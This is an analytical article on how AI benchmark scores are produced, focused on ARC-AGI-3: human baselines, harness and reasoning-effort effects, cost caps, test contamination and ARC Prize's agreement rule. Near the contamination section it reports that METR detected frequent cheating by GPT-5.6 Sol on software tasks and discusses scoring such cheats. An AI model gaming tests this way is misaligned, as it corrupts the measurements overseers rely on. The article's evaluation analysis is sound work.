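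The payment scheme may have lowered participants' results. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned the same $5 for every game they solved, so skipping hard games was a sensible way to earn more. Some moved quickly through the games, abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones, but the foundation attributed this to a misunderstanding of the incentives and excluded their sessions. The forum post had made the same criticism of how the ARC-AGI-2 study paid its participants.

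### What Astra's 96% means

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's own software for managing the model's context, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The 96% figure covers only the levels Astra completed, as Buntz explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026).

Beating the baseline is in one respect a stronger result than it sounds, because the baseline is drawn only from people who finished the level. If five of ten people finish, the baseline is the third-best of those five. A model that uses fewer actions than that has outperformed at least eight of the ten people, since it has beaten at least three finishers and the five who didn't finish.

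The 96% compares only the number of actions Astra took with the median player's number on each level. The median player can be a different person each time, so the figure doesn't show how Astra compares with any single person or with the best players. Participants earned money for finishing games, so they had little reason to use fewer actions, and pressing a button to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. A model can reason at length before each move without adding to its action count.

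In OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That is a fair description if "human" means the median person who finished each level. It doesn't show whether Astra learned the games in as little time as people do, or at as low a cost.

### Placing AI within the human population

Google DeepMind's ten-ability framework locates a system within the distribution of human scores instead of comparing it with a single human score. Burnell and colleagues want testers to recruit a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of a US high-school education. They want the sample to capture a wide range of human ability, but they set a minimum level of schooling because they think real-world tasks require knowledge that people usually gain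 in school.

A system above the median on all ten abilities would match at least half the sample on each one, and a system at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. Burnell and colleagues say that even a 99th-percentile result would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. They note that requiring a system to match the best person in the sample would be a stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

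Ten people per task are far too few to show that a system is at the 99th percentile or above. A system that is better than only 74% of the population has about a 5% chance of outperforming all ten people in a random sample, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that it is at the 99th percentile or above, the system would need to outperform everyone in a random sample of about 300.

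The choice of population matters as much as the sample size. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, which sets a higher bar than a sample of everyone who finished secondary school. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world's population. They rate a task's difficulty as

L = −log_B(p)

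where p is the share of people who would succeed and B sets the size of each step. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population on these tasks, so Romero and colleagues have a language model estimate p from the results of existing tests and descriptions of who took them. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. This check is useful, but it can't show how accurate the estimates are for populations that none of the tests included.

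Romero and colleagues also cite a review by Wei and colleagues (2025), which found widespread faults in the human baselines used to evaluate AI. Many studies used small samples, recruited whoever was easy to find, gave people and models different sets of questions, or reported no uncertainty. Better reporting would at least make these faults visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

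ARC Prize has published much of this information for its own studies, along with step-by-step recordings of people playing the public games. But it describes its ARC-AGI-3 testers as a "small uncontrolled panel", so their median may differ from the general public's.

### Tests that no single person could pass

A representative sample of people is of little use as a baseline for expert benchmarks, because most people would score close to zero. Even experts would do badly outside their own fields. On an exam with 100 subjects of equal size, a specialist who can answer 90% of the questions in one subject and 5% of the rest would score about 6%. A team of 100 such specialists, one for each subject, would score 90% if each answered only the questions in their own subject.

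Both figures are legitimate human baselines, but they support different claims. A model that scores 50% knows far more than any one specialist but does worse than specialists in their own fields. For the second comparison, testers can give each expert only questions from that expert's field. Romero and colleagues mention that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions.

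Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 attempt to find a human baseline for that benchmark. About forty subject experts and exceptional mathematics undergraduates competed at MIT in eight teams. They had four and a half hours and internet access, but couldn't use generative AI. Most of the 23 problems matched the participants' specialisms, since the organisers wanted to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge.

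The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, then among the best models on FrontierMath, solved 22%, which was less than one problem more than the average team.

Epoch AI put human performance on these problems at around 20–30%, between the average team score and the combined score. It thought the average was probably too low because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects, and that the combined score was probably too high because people got up to eight attempts at a problem while the model got only one.

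The competition also had a larger share of the hardest problems than the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, roughly double the 19% it actually scored on the full benchmark, so the adjustment is a poor guide to what people would have scored.

More time might have helped the teams. The model took 5–20 minutes per problem, while survey respondents among the participants spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The organisers also marked the teams' answers before the 2026 audit found faults in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so some correct human answers may have received no credit. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier is far above any of these figures, but the teams worked on different problems under a tight time limit, so their results don't measure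 how much better Astra is than a group of specialists with several days to work.

### Do people and models take the same test?

Even when people and models get the same problems, they may get them in different forms. A person playing ARC-AGI-3 sees coloured shapes and presses buttons or keys. A model may receive the same screen as a grid of 4,096 numbers and has to return its move as text.

ARC Prize replies that it tries to follow the same procedure for everyone, so that no test-taker benefits from extra information, context or strategy. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, people and models got the same short instructions and list of available actions, and neither group was told it was taking an ARC test. Only first attempts counted. ARC Prize had also collected results from people who played preview games online, but didn't use them for scoring because some players might have practised before logging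 in.

This is a good answer to the charge that people had better instructions, but it doesn't show that the two tests were equally hard. If testers replaced the coloured screen with 4,096 numbers, people would have the same information, but most would probably do much worse. That experiment would give some idea of how much the display helps them.

The foundation also has evidence that the text format doesn't prevent a model from playing well. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built for such games. So the model could handle the format once it had a suitable strategy, but the format may still have made a strategy harder to find.

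People and models also differ in how much practice they have had, even when neither is told the name of the test. A participant may have played video games for years, and a model may have trained on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

People and models also differ in their limits and costs. People had at most 30 minutes per game but no fixed limit on actions, while the testers stop a model that uses five times the median number of actions on a level. At about nine games per session, a person cost roughly $20 per game, including the bonus for solving it, while Astra's run at its highest setting with OpenAI's software cost about $315 per game. On ARC-AGI-2, the model cost less than a person. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, while a person received a session fee plus $5 for each task solved.

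Burnell and colleagues recommend giving human participants the same tools the AI is expected to use. That works for a calculator or a search engine, but memory is harder to equalise. People remember something of earlier moves, whereas a model under ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra did far better on the same games when OpenAI's software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

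## Test conditions: the model, the harness and the budget

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same 55 semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize used a different harness and reasoning setting for each score. A benchmark score measures a model together with the software and settings around it, although people usually quote it as a measure of the model alone.

### Model, product or purpose-built system

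A score published under a model's name can come from any of these:

- A bare model, or something close to it. The tester uses the same minimal harness for every model. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize sends the model a puzzle and takes back a grid. A game takes many moves, so every model needs some harness to play ARC-AGI-3.
- A model with its maker's software. The tester switches on general features that the company offers to all its customers, such as one that manages long conversations.
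- A system built for the benchmark. Someone designs the instructions, the tools or a whole program around this kind of task, and the model is one component.

Schema, a harness described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a system of the last kind. It has a language model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against the game so far, and use the program to plan its moves. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored 99% on the public games. Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on the same games with the official harness, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026).

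ARC Prize hasn't verified the 99% score. When Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game with Fable 5 and kept the higher score. Official runs don't allow a second try. Still, the reruns can't account for most of the 94-point gain, so the harness must have made a very large difference.

Some purpose-built systems have to run on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that had nine hours to run on a single graphics card.

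### Effort, tools, memory and cost

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% at low effort, 71.7% at medium and 72.1% at high. The average cost per task rose from $1.68 to $2.39 to $2.74. Going from medium to high raised the score by only 0.4 points, or about half a puzzle on a test of 120.

Testers can also spend more by letting a model try each task many times. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes tests of o3, an early reasoning model, with 6 and with 1,024 samples per puzzle. The 6-sample run scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles and cost $2,680. The 1,024-sample run used 172 times as much computing, so at the same price per unit of computing it would have cost about $460,000.

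Tools are programs the model can call, such as a web browser or a way to run code. ARC Prize switches them off by default and declares any exception. It rules out web search because a search could leak semi-private items to the web.

Memory is the information the harness carries from one request to the next. It matters little for a single puzzle but a lot in a game, where the model has to learn from its earlier moves.

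Model makers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and they charge more for output than input. The programmer Simon Willison gives Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the harness sends 50,000 tokens of game history with each move and the model writes 2,000 tokens in reply, each move costs $0.50 for input and $0.10 for output. A game of 100 moves then costs $60, ignoring any discount for repeated text. If the model reasons more and writes 4,000 tokens per move, but finishes in 60 moves, the game costs $42. More reasoning can therefore make a run cheaper, as it generally did with Astra.

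### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

The dispute over harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol, two months before Astra. The model scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026, which puzzled OpenAI. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness.

After each move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 screens.

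OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and with compaction, which summarises the older part of a conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so the change of harness took Sol from far below that level to fairly close to it. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings.

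When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it under two conditions. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The provider adapter uses the model maker's features for managing context. For OpenAI's models, it preserves reasoning between requests, in a form the tester can't read, and compacts long conversations. The results for the four highest reasoning settings were as follows.

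| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, 62.7% from maximum and 99.9% from high, so the usual comparison changes both the harness and the setting. At any given setting, the adapter run scored higher and cost less.

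Reasoning effort mattered far more under the standard harness than with the adapter. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning was set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort under the standard harness. This is odd if preserved reasoning explains the adapter's advantage, since a model with reasoning set to "none" should have little reasoning to preserve. At that setting, the adapter probably helped mostly through how it handled the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize would have to switch on the adapter's features one at a time to find out.

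ARC Prize also compared efficiency on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved under both harnesses. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. These figures leave out the games that Astra solved under only one harness, so they don't describe the average game.

### Why 99.9% and 7.8% don't belong together

OpenAI reported Astra's 99.9% in its launch announcement, and many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin notes that The Next Web's own launch coverage did so too. Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter, so the 92-point difference reflects both a better model and better memory.

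Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 54.9 points higher than Sol's 7.8%. Changing Astra's harness and effort setting added the other 37.2 points. The size of each contribution depends on which change comes first, so the harness can't be credited with exactly 37.2 points. Giving Sol the better memory first might have added more or less. On the public games, it added 25 points.

Constantin's title goes too far in the other direction. A harness that only manages memory can't play the games, and Sol scored only 38.3% on the public set with much the same help. Astra did much better than Sol with or without the adapter.

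A similar mix-up had happened in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI had used the public games, while Opus 5's score came from the semi-private ones. The two sets differ in difficulty. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and 1.5%. These results fit ARC Prize's statement at launch that the public games are easier, not its current policy, which says they are harder.

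ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label the harness for each result. But the summary table on its *Results* page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% with no harness named. A reader who relies on that table will make the same comparison that misled people in September.

### The scores of December 2026

By December, several companies had models that scored close to 100% with an adapter. The adapter scores below are from ARC Prize's results table, and the standard-harness scores are from Faisal. ARC Prize's table doesn't show which harness was used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter, since the model scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

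| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The models' ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter and Fable 5.2 leads without it, while Gemini 4 Argon is last in both cases.

Both of Fable 5.2's leads could be due to chance. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points. With the adapter, Fable 5.2 fell short of a perfect score by little more than one game and led Argon by about a seventh of a game. Under the standard harness, it led GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points, but the standard error of that difference could be as high as 8 points if the two runs are treated as independent. Both models played the same games, so results for each game would allow a more precise comparison.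 Argon's 20-point deficit to GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to attribute to chance.

Scores span 2.5 points on the adapter version of the test and 31.4 on the standard version, so only the standard version still separates the leading models. It is less clear what ability those differences reflect. Fable 5.2 may be better at working out unfamiliar games or at writing useful notes to itself, or its training may happen to suit the harness.

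### The case for a common harness

If testers change the model and the harness together, they can't tell which one caused a difference in scores. If they use the same harness for every model, any difference comes from the models or from how well each model suits the harness. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize also reasoned that a simple harness makes a model's shortcomings more visible.

A minimal harness also keeps its designer's knowledge of the test out of the score. Someone who has played the public games can build a good strategy into the software, and the score then partly reflects that person's intelligence. Such help can be narrow. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a purpose-built harness let Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant of one game almost perfectly, but the model still scored 0% on another game with the same harness.

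This objection is serious under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which counts knowledge supplied in advance against the result. In a reply to OpenAI that The Decoder reports, Chollet rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that a company developed for other purposes and offers to all its customers. This rule may be hard to enforce, because a company can try many general settings on the public games and adopt the ones that score best, without mentioning ARC in any of them.

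One argument for the standard harness, even if it makes the games harder, is that deciding what to write down is a real test of understanding. A person who knew that their memory would be wiped after every move could still note the rules worked out so far, the current plan and what to try next. Models can do the same, and since June the instructions have explicitly said that they can carry context forward. The notes are also ordinary text, so other people can read them to see what the model had concluded, which they can't do with the reasoning that the adapter preserves for OpenAI's models.

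### The case for the maker's harness

OpenAI trains its models to reason privately, keep that reasoning as part of the conversation and summarise when the conversation gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, work the same way, so their users never use a model that forgets its reasoning after every step. A test that removes this memory mismeasures what the technology can do for its users, and can make a capable model look incapable.

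A common harness isn't neutral either, because it can favor models that reply in a certain way. In its own testing, ARC Prize found that under the original instructions, GPT and Gemini models returned only a move, such as "ACTION1", while other models also wrote out their reasoning. The harness carried forward what models wrote in their replies, so the GPT and Gemini models had almost none of their earlier reasoning to draw on in later turns.

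ARC Prize rewrote the instructions in June 2026 but didn't retest the six models it had already tested, because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable, even though both come from the official harness.

The Decoder mentions a related complaint that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's already had. Chollet accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

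### Choosing the score that fits the claim

The two sides disagree mainly about whether memory is part of the ability under test or part of the equipment, and benchmarks don't settle the question. Burnell et al. and Hendrycks et al. both count memory as a component of general intelligence, and on that view it is odd for testers to take away a model's working memory. But crediting the model with memory that engineers built around it is also odd, unless the claim is about the whole system.

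The adapter score of 99.9% is the right one for claims about the product, such as whether OpenAI's customers can get an AI that learns unfamiliar games. It is also the fairer score to compare with human results, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

The standard score supports a narrower claim, that one model plays better than another when both have only their own notes to rely on. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, which supports that claim for Fable, subject to the uncertainty above. These scores don't show that Anthropic's product is better at such games than OpenAI's.

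A purpose-built harness like Schema is useful for refuting claims that a model can't do a task. If the harness contains no solutions and succeeds on games its designers have never seen, the model inside must have abilities that the plain test missed. Schema's published result covers only public games, so it doesn't show this. Even success on unseen games wouldn't show that the model could have come up with the method by itself.

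The choice of harness hardly matters when a model does well under every reasonable one. But GPT-6.2 Astra's score moves by 30 points depending on the harness, so a claim that gives only one of its scores leaves out information the reader needs.

### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of each run at $10,000, with no exceptions for semi-private runs. All eight Astra runs in the table above exceeded the cap, by $7,332 to $38,090. Together they cost about $226,000 at the prices ARC Prize reported.

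ARC Prize doesn't explain the discrepancy in the policy or in its leaderboard notes. The notes cover both harnesses, so someone updated them after the Astra tests, but they still include the rule that the leaderboard shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize published the Astra costs, so this looks more like an outdated rule than an attempt to hide an exception.

Free credits are a possible explanation. Under the policy, ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices and accepts free credits from AI companies, on condition that the companies get no say over the testing. A run priced at $26,098 could therefore have cost ARC Prize much less. But the policy makes no exception for runs paid for with credits, and ARC Prize hasn't offered this explanation.

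The limit would have made a big difference to Astra's score. Under the standard harness at maximum effort, the model cost an average of $475 per game. If the testers had stopped at $10,000 and marked the remaining games as failures, Astra would have played about 21 of the 55 games and scored at most 38%.

In June, after Opus 4.8 also went over $10,000, ARC Prize said it would set a hard maximum for each game, which is a gentler rule. Dividing $10,000 equally would allow about $182 per game. A model might lose few points if its most expensive games were ones it would have failed anyway, but in a game it was slowly winning, it would lose any points it would have earned after the cut-off. If ARC Prize applied such a maximum to GPT-5.6 Sol in July but not to Astra in September, the two models also had different budgets.

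Contest entries have much tighter limits. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, they had a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. A contest entry may therefore score below a commercial model more because of its budget than its method. Costs on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* fall in between. OPINE-World, in which one AI agent plays while another rewrites and tests a program that models the game, reports 78.4% on the public games for $1,040.

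### What a report has to state

For another tester to repeat a result, the report needs to give:

- the exact model version, the date of the test and the reasoning setting
- the harness and its version, with the full instructions sent to the model
- what the model keeps between requests, how much of it, and what happens when it runs out of room
- every tool the model could use, including internet access
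- which set of items it took, and how many
- the number of runs and of attempts per item, and whether the score is an average, a single result or the best one
- the limits on time, moves and money, and how the testers scored unfinished items
- the total cost, the prices behind it and who paid
- the outputs for each item, where publishing them wouldn't expose the test

ARC Prize publishes its testing code, the settings for each model, and move-by-move replays of ARC-AGI-3 runs. When it omits a reasoning setting, its policy is to say so and explain why, as it did when Opus 4.8 at maximum effort kept timing out on ARC-AGI-2.

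A full label for Astra's lower score would be: GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort, standard harness, no added tools, 55 semi-private games, one run, September 2026, 62.7%, $26,098 at retail prices. The higher score needs the same kind of label, with "high effort", "OpenAI provider adapter" and a cost of $18,817. Even with these details, an outsider could repeat the procedure only on the public games, and only while OpenAI keeps the same model and adapter available.

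## Contamination: had the system seen the test?

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the web, so a model may have seen a question before being tested on it. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* describes a case from 2024 in which many leading models had trained on files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Those files included the answers to the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and programs from past contests that solve some of them.

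The effect on a score depends on how many items the system has seen and how well it would have done anyway. Suppose it has seen a share c of the items and gets a share q of those right, and its success rate on unseen items is p. Its score is

s = (1 − c)p + cq

Contamination can raise a mediocre system's score much more than a very good one's. If a system would answer 50% of the items correctly without contamination, memorising the answers to a fifth of the items raises its score to 60%. A system that would otherwise score 95% rises only to 96%.

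### Degrees of exposure

Contamination is clearest when the system has already seen the exact test question and its answer. A correct response then gives no evidence of reasoning, because the system could have recalled it. Seeing only the question does less harm, but people who discuss a hard puzzle online often post the answer too.

A paraphrased test item has different wording but the same solution. For example, rotating an ARC puzzle by 90 degrees and swapping its colours can change nearly every number in the file without changing the rule. How much a paraphrase in the training data distorts the score depends on what makes the item hard. A model that has seen a school arithmetic problem with different numbers still has to do the calculation. In a research-level problem, the hard part is usually finding the idea, and a model that has read the idea in other words can skip that step.

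Developers can also train a model on synthetic items made in the style of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A model generates new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating the loop can produce millions of examples. None has to match a withheld puzzle, but with enough of them, most withheld puzzles will resemble something the model has practised. The score still shows that the model can solve ARC puzzles, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle a kind of problem it hadn't practised.

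Familiarity with the format is a milder form of exposure. A model may have learned that ARC grids arrive as lists of numbers and that the rules tend to involve shapes and symmetry. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 include public training puzzles that deliberately introduce the format and basic concepts. The 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, are meant as a demonstration, not as training material. Familiarity with the format is not enough to solve a puzzle, but it can be a sign that a model has had other exposure.

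Finally, an agent with a web browser may find the answers online during the test, even if its training data contained nothing relevant. Its score is then fair evidence that it can answer such questions with internet access, but not that it can work out the answers itself.

Agents can also look for other shortcuts during a test, and testers then have to decide how to count the results. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating attempts. For example, if an agent passes 70 out of 100 tasks, including 20 by cheating, it scores 70% if the testers accept every pass, 50% if they count the cheats as failures, and 62.5% if they drop those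 20 tasks.

### Keeping the items secret

Test-makers rely mainly on withholding items, but ARC Prize sends its semi-private set to another company's computers almost every time it tests a commercial model. Its results table lists 38 entries from 14 companies between 9 June and 20 November 2026. If each company had a 1% chance of accidentally keeping the items, independently of the others, the chance that at least one had done so would be about 13%. Such a leak would contaminate only that company's models, unless the items spread further.

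To reduce the risk, ARC Prize requires a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store the requests it receives. Outsiders can't inspect the provider's servers, so they have to trust it to comply. The agreement also doesn't stop a provider from learning from its score, so ARC Prize has a policy that providers shouldn't treat the tests as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback.

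Under the policy, a company whose model ARC Prize tests through its paid service should also have revenue of more than $10 million a month. The idea is that customers with many different needs give the company a reason to build a model that works generally rather than one tuned to a benchmark. This is a weak safeguard, because a large company also gains publicity from a high score.

ARC Prize's ban on web search keeps the puzzles from leaking, and it also stops a model from looking up answers.

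Some test-makers add a marker string, a long random code, to every file of public test items. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. This works only if developers cooperate, and it misses questions that someone has copied without the marker, posted as a screenshot or rewritten. The marker can also help detect contamination, because a model that can recite the code has probably trained on a page that contained it. However, that page may have been an article about marker strings with no test items in it.

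ARC Prize also aims to release a new version of its benchmark about once a year. A new version protects against contamination only if its items differ from the old ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test for this. The designers asked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game needs a 400-line program, and a single program of 400 lines or fewer can play both, the games are probably too alike.

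The annual schedule looks slow compared with recent progress in AI. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and by early September Astra had scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. That score isn't necessarily due to contamination, but it left ARC Prize without a harder version to test the model on.

### Detecting exposure

Developers can search their training data for text that overlaps with the test, such as any run of a dozen words that appears in both. This search finds exact copies but misses translations, images and paraphrases, and it can wrongly flag a question that quotes a well-known document. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't repeat the search.

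Outsiders can test whether a model has memorised a question's wording by giving it the first half and asking for the rest. If the model reproduces an unusual sentence exactly, it has almost certainly seen the text.

A subtler version uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words. Testers write four rewordings of each of 100 questions and check which version the model rates most probable. If all five are equally natural, a model that wasn't trained on the questions would rate the original highest about 20 times. A count of 45 would be more than six standard deviations above that. But the original may read better than the rewordings, and many commercial models don't provide the probabilities. A model can also have learned a solution without being able to reproduce the question, so a negative result doesn't rule out exposure.

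Test-makers can check for contamination without looking inside the model by writing new items of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones and comparing the scores. If a system gets 70% on 120 old items and 58% on 120 new ones, the drop is about two standard errors. That is reasonable evidence that the system had seen the old items, provided the new ones are no harder.

A semi-private test set can serve as a less exposed counterpart to a public one. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq, a startup that builds puzzle-solving systems on other companies' models, found that many of those models did significantly worse on semi-private sets than on public ones, so it expected its own system's score to drop on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq announced a public score above the 60% average for people, and ARC Prize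 verified a version built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54% on the semi-private puzzles. The two results may have come from different mixes of models, so exposure to the public puzzles isn't the only possible explanation for the drop.

Another approach is to use items that appeared after the model's training ended. Epoch AI's Erdős conjectures were all open in August 2026, so the first models tested on them had no published solutions to memorise. Models trained on the solutions found since then will have an advantage.

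Dates can also show that a clean test is no longer possible. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but two of the models in the study, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have trained on material about particular games, and they conclude only that the public set is saturated. Even a question written after a model's stated cut-off date may not be a clean test, because companies may keep updating a model after that date and a new question can rest on an old idea.

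A model trained on a million lookalike puzzles could pass all of these checks. It would have no test wording to reproduce, its training data would contain no exact copies of test items, and its training would help as much with new items as with old ones.

### ARC Prize's agreement rule

When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's solution, it compares the results on its public and semi-private test sets. It accepts the score only if the two are in "good agreement", which means within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the relative difficulty of the two sets varies between versions.

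The 2024 leaderboard announcement gives both scores for five systems, so it is possible to try today's 10-point limit on them.

| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap in points | Within 10? | Share of public score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 | Yes | 102% |
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | 22 | No | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 | Yes | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | Yes | 56% |
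| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | Yes | 56% |

Icecuber, the only system to fail, couldn't have memorised puzzles from GitHub. It won the first ARC contest in 2020 with a program that searches through combinations of hand-written grid operations. If it was tested on all 400 public puzzles and 100 semi-private ones, its 22-point drop between the two sets is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The public puzzles may have been easier, or the designer may have chosen operations that suited them. In 2024, ARC Prize listed both possibilities, along with contamination and the small size of the sets, and said it didn't know the cause.

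Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write and refine many small programs for each puzzle and picked the most promising. The score was similar on the semi-private set, which is good evidence that the method didn't rely heavily on memorised public answers. It doesn't show that the two sets were equally hard, because on sets of 400 and 100 puzzles the standard error of the gap is about 5.5 points, so a true drop of nearly 10 points could have gone unnoticed.

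A fixed limit is also a weak test for low scorers. GPT-4o lost 44% of its public score, not much less than icecuber's 56%, but it passed easily because its public score was so low. A model that had memorised 9% of the public puzzles and could solve no others would also pass, with scores of 9% and 0%.

The 15-point limit for ARC-AGI-3 is a weak check at both ends of the scale. Of the 19 ARC-AGI-3 scores in ARC Prize's results table, ten are below 15% and six are above 96%. ARC Prize doesn't apply the agreement rule to these commercial models, but their results show where scores tend to fall. A system that scored 2.5% on the semi-private games could score seven times as much on the public ones and still pass. One that scored 96% on the semi-private games couldn't exceed the limit by doing better on the public ones, because the maximum score is 100%.

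### How often would an honest system fail?

ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in each set, so three percentage points is 3.6 puzzles. If each puzzle is scored as right or wrong, a system exceeds the limit when its totals on the two sets differ by four or more. As a hypothetical case, we assume that a system has seen neither set and that both sets are random draws from the same large pool of puzzles.

| True success rate | Chance of missing the 3-point limit |
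|---|---|
| 50% | about 65% |
| 75% | about 60% |
| 90% | about 45% |
| 95% | about 30% |

ARC Prize matched the two sets for difficulty, so the real chances are lower than these, though perhaps not by much. Even if the sets were perfectly matched, a system that always solved half the puzzles and had a 50% chance of solving each of the others would miss the limit about 52% of the time.

The limit catches most large effects, but failing it is very weak evidence for rejecting a score. A system with a true rate of 50% whose public score was raised 10 points by exposure would fail about 89% of the time. An uncontaminated system with the same ability would fail about 65% of the time, so failure is only about 1.4 times as likely for the contaminated system. For systems near 50%, a limit of about 13 points would pass 95% of uncontaminated entries, but it would also pass more of the contaminated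 ones.

Real results fall on both sides of the limit. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that scored 76.1% on the public puzzles and a verified 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The 3.2-point gap is just outside the limit, though ARC Prize may not have had the rule when it verified the score. The gap is also only about 0.6 of a standard error. Land measured the public result himself, and the semi-private run cost twice as much per puzzle, so the conditions may have differed.

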